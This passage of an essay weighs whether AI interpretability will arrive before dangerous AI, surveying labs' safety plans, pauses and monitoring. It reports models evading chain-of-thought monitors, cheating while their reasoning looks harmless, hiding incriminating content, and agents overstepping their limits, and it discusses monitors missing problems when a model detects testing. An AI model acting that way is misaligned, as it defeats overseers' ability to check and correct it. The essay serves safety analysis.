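The two dates also affect each other. If dangerous AI arrives within three years, it will probably be because AI has been doing much of the research, which should speed up interpretability too. The 37% figure therefore fits a three-year wait better than the 6% figure. If a fast world with three years left and a slow world with 14 are equally likely, the overall chance of understanding in time is about 47%, compared with 31% if research moves at the slow speed in both. But 47% is probably too high, because explanations are harder to check than capability improvements, so interpretability may speed up less.

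There also won't be a single date on which AI becomes dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in September 2026. This means that, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards and monitoring. This dangerous capability therefore arrived before a full explanation of how the model works.

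### What the published plans need

None of the main published plans requires researchers to explain a whole model by a certain date. They differ in how much they rely on weaker forms of interpretability.

Anthropic uses interpretability as supporting evidence, alongside other tests, in its alignment assessments. It argues that these assessments and its monitoring are enough to show that its current models pose a "very low (though not negligible)" risk of catastrophic sabotage. The company also thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to be consistently running systematic alignment audits by then.

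If interpretability comes late, these audits will be weaker, but nothing in the plan stops automatically. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's scaling policy by the research organisation GovAI, lists what Anthropic has promised to do regardless of what its competitors do. When its models become capable of high-stakes sabotage, it will describe their capabilities and its monitoring in detail. When they can automate research, it will pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Since October, those goals have had dates for security, safeguards and policy but not for alignment. The plan can therefore continue even if interpretability progresses slowly, but outsiders can't tell how weak the evidence would have to be before Anthropic held a model back. Amodei's goal for 2027 is more demanding because it requires a reliable detector, but it is a research target, not a condition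 for releasing models.

Google DeepMind also gives interpretability a supporting role. In April 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes two lines of defence against a misaligned model. Developers first try to train the model well, with AI helping people to judge its work, and then use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if training fails. Interpretability can strengthen both. The pivot that Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced later that year fits this role. If interpretability tools come late, developers will have to rely more on the other defences.

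OpenAI has relied more heavily on a detector, but one that monitors models' written reasoning instead of their internals. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls this monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked. Like many of the scientists in the record, he compares the study of neural networks to neuroscience. Researchers can find small mechanisms in a network, but its overall behaviour "evades a description we can fully understand". He also thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon without help from more powerful AI. If monitoring fails before anything replaces it, he expects the lack of confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress in general.

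The US government wants breakthroughs in AI research but has not made its own use of AI depend on them. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has a heading calling for investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". An encyclopedia article, *AI Action Plan*, reports that the plan tells DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme on these subjects with the National Science Foundation and the government's AI testing centre. The plan also calls for them to have priority in the next national research strategy. But the same part of the plan calls for the government and the military to adopt AI faster, and neither has to wait for the research, so if the breakthroughs take twenty years, officials will spend most of that time using systems nobody can explain.

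### Models reveal less in their written reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning has been an easy substitute for interpretability. A second AI can read the steps the model writes out before it answers and flag signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argued that this gave developers a unique but fragile opportunity to oversee AI.

Monitoring works best when a model has to write out its reasoning. A language model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces the next word, so on hard enough problems it needs to record intermediate results. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade monitors on such tasks.

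But models often don't need the reasoning they write. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that correct answers to grade-school math problems often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. Models whose reasoning the researchers had swapped lost their accuracy only on large problems. Monitoring a model's explanation of an easier problem may therefore reveal little about how the model solved it.

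Training can make this worse. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing down bad intentions can teach it to cheat while its reasoning looks harmless. To avoid this, OpenAI has tried not to train the written reasoning directly, and it hid that reasoning from users of its first reasoning model partly for the same purpose.

Models' written reasoning has become less informative. OpenAI had earlier described it as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the set of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning "is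 greatly expanded", and proposes that developers publish more about how well monitoring works on their models.

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to train many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models have become better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
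- They can solve more problems without writing any reasoning at all.

These findings don't mean that Astra is hiding a plan. OpenAI found no sign of secret codes in its reasoning, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which people asked for it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is encouraging if the monitors still catch the same share of problems. But if Astra reveals less, some of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

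OpenAI and Lindsey both conclude that developers need auditing methods that examine more than a model's written reasoning. A delay in interpretability mattered less when monitors could read most of a model's important reasoning. Developers may now need internal detectors within a year or two, even if AI capabilities develop more slowly than the AI Futures Project expects.

### Slowing down until understanding catches up

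One response is to delay the dangerous capability. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Anthropic plans to publish, by 15 January 2027, proposals for governments to control the pace of AI development, or to explain why it has decided not to.

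A short delay could help a lot if interpretability is already moving quickly. In the worked example, extending the time available from three years to five raises the chance of a full explanation from 37% to 60% if research is three times as fast, but only from 6% to 17% at the old speed. A pause in capabilities would also keep explanations current for longer, because researchers could keep studying the same models.

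A pause "until we understand" might last for decades. Reaching a 90% chance of success would take about 38 years at the old speed, or 13 at the faster one. The faster speed might not last during a pause, since it comes from better AI. Pachocki points out that advances in alignment have often depended on advances in capability, and he sees the need to defend against other people's AI as the strongest argument for continuing to build smarter models quickly. Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause, though he and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a realistic plan.

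A pause with a smaller, checkable goal is much easier to end. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents overstepped their limits in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. During that time it improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a major one on 28 August 2026 under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI didn't wait to understand the models, so the episode is evidence that it can stop for specific safety work, but not that it would stop for years.

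### Using partial tools together

The other response is to accept that understanding will be incomplete and use several imperfect safeguards. For example, developers could read a model's written reasoning, inspect its activations, test its behaviour and restrict what it can do. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that use both the written reasoning and direct access to the network's internals.

Combining tools can work well if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three tools catches 60% of serious problems. If their failures are independent, all three miss a problem only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, so together they catch about 94%. But suppose all three miss the same fifth of the problems, perhaps because the model detects that it is being tested, and each catches 75% of the rest. Each tool still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only about 79%. Adding tools also adds false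 alarms. If each wrongly flags 4% of harmless cases, the three together could flag more than 11%.

Internal methods are valuable here even if they are no more accurate than the other tools, because a model's activations may reveal intentions that it hides in its written output. Detecting those intentions doesn't require explaining the whole model. But developers have to measure how often the tools fail on the same problem, and they can do that only with known problems, such as flaws they planted themselves.

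Partial tools are also better at finding danger than at ruling it out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little". A company can reasonably stop a release because a tool found a serious problem, but it needs more evidence than a clean result to go ahead with one.

For the next few years, tools that explain only part of a model seem a more realistic basis for a safety plan than a full explanation, because they can improve safety before anyone explains a whole model. They are still not a good argument against slowing down, because if AI research accelerates as much as the AI Futures Project expects, developers will need time to test whether the tools work on each new model. Plans based on either partial tools or full explanations would therefore benefit from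 pauses tied to specific tests, such as finding most of a set of hidden flaws with few false alarms.

### Could a low forecast do harm?

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. If funders and students hear that researchers have a 6% chance of explaining a leading model within three years, they may take their money and careers elsewhere, slowing progress further. Some people in AI safety already favour less principled methods because they expect powerful AI before interpretability matures.

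James Henry, who develops interpretability tools, replies that the odds of catastrophe should affect how much we spend on understanding AI, but not whether we try. He argues that reading a model's internals helps people notice the danger in time if it is high, or find out that it is low. He also cites Nanda's view that useful work on systems that come before superintelligence would be enough to justify the investment.

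That is a good reason to keep the field going, but security and other safety research need money too. To decide how much interpretability should get, funders need to know how much the chance of success would change with extra effort. In the worked example, tripling the speed of research adds 31 percentage points to the chance of success within three years. That is nearly as much as the 35 points it adds to the chance within 14 years, even though the three-year forecast starts lower. So a low forecast alone doesn't show that more money would be wasted, though nobody knows whether more money could triple the speed of research.

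Exaggerating the forecast would be a poor way to protect the field. Markram's ten-year promise didn't save his simulation, and an exaggerated forecast for interpretability could do more damage, because a company might build more dangerous models expecting the tools to check them to be ready. Forecasters can reduce the risk of discouraging people by giving separate probabilities for a full explanation, a reliable detector and useful supporting evidence, so that pessimism about a full explanation doesn't lead funders to abandon the other two.
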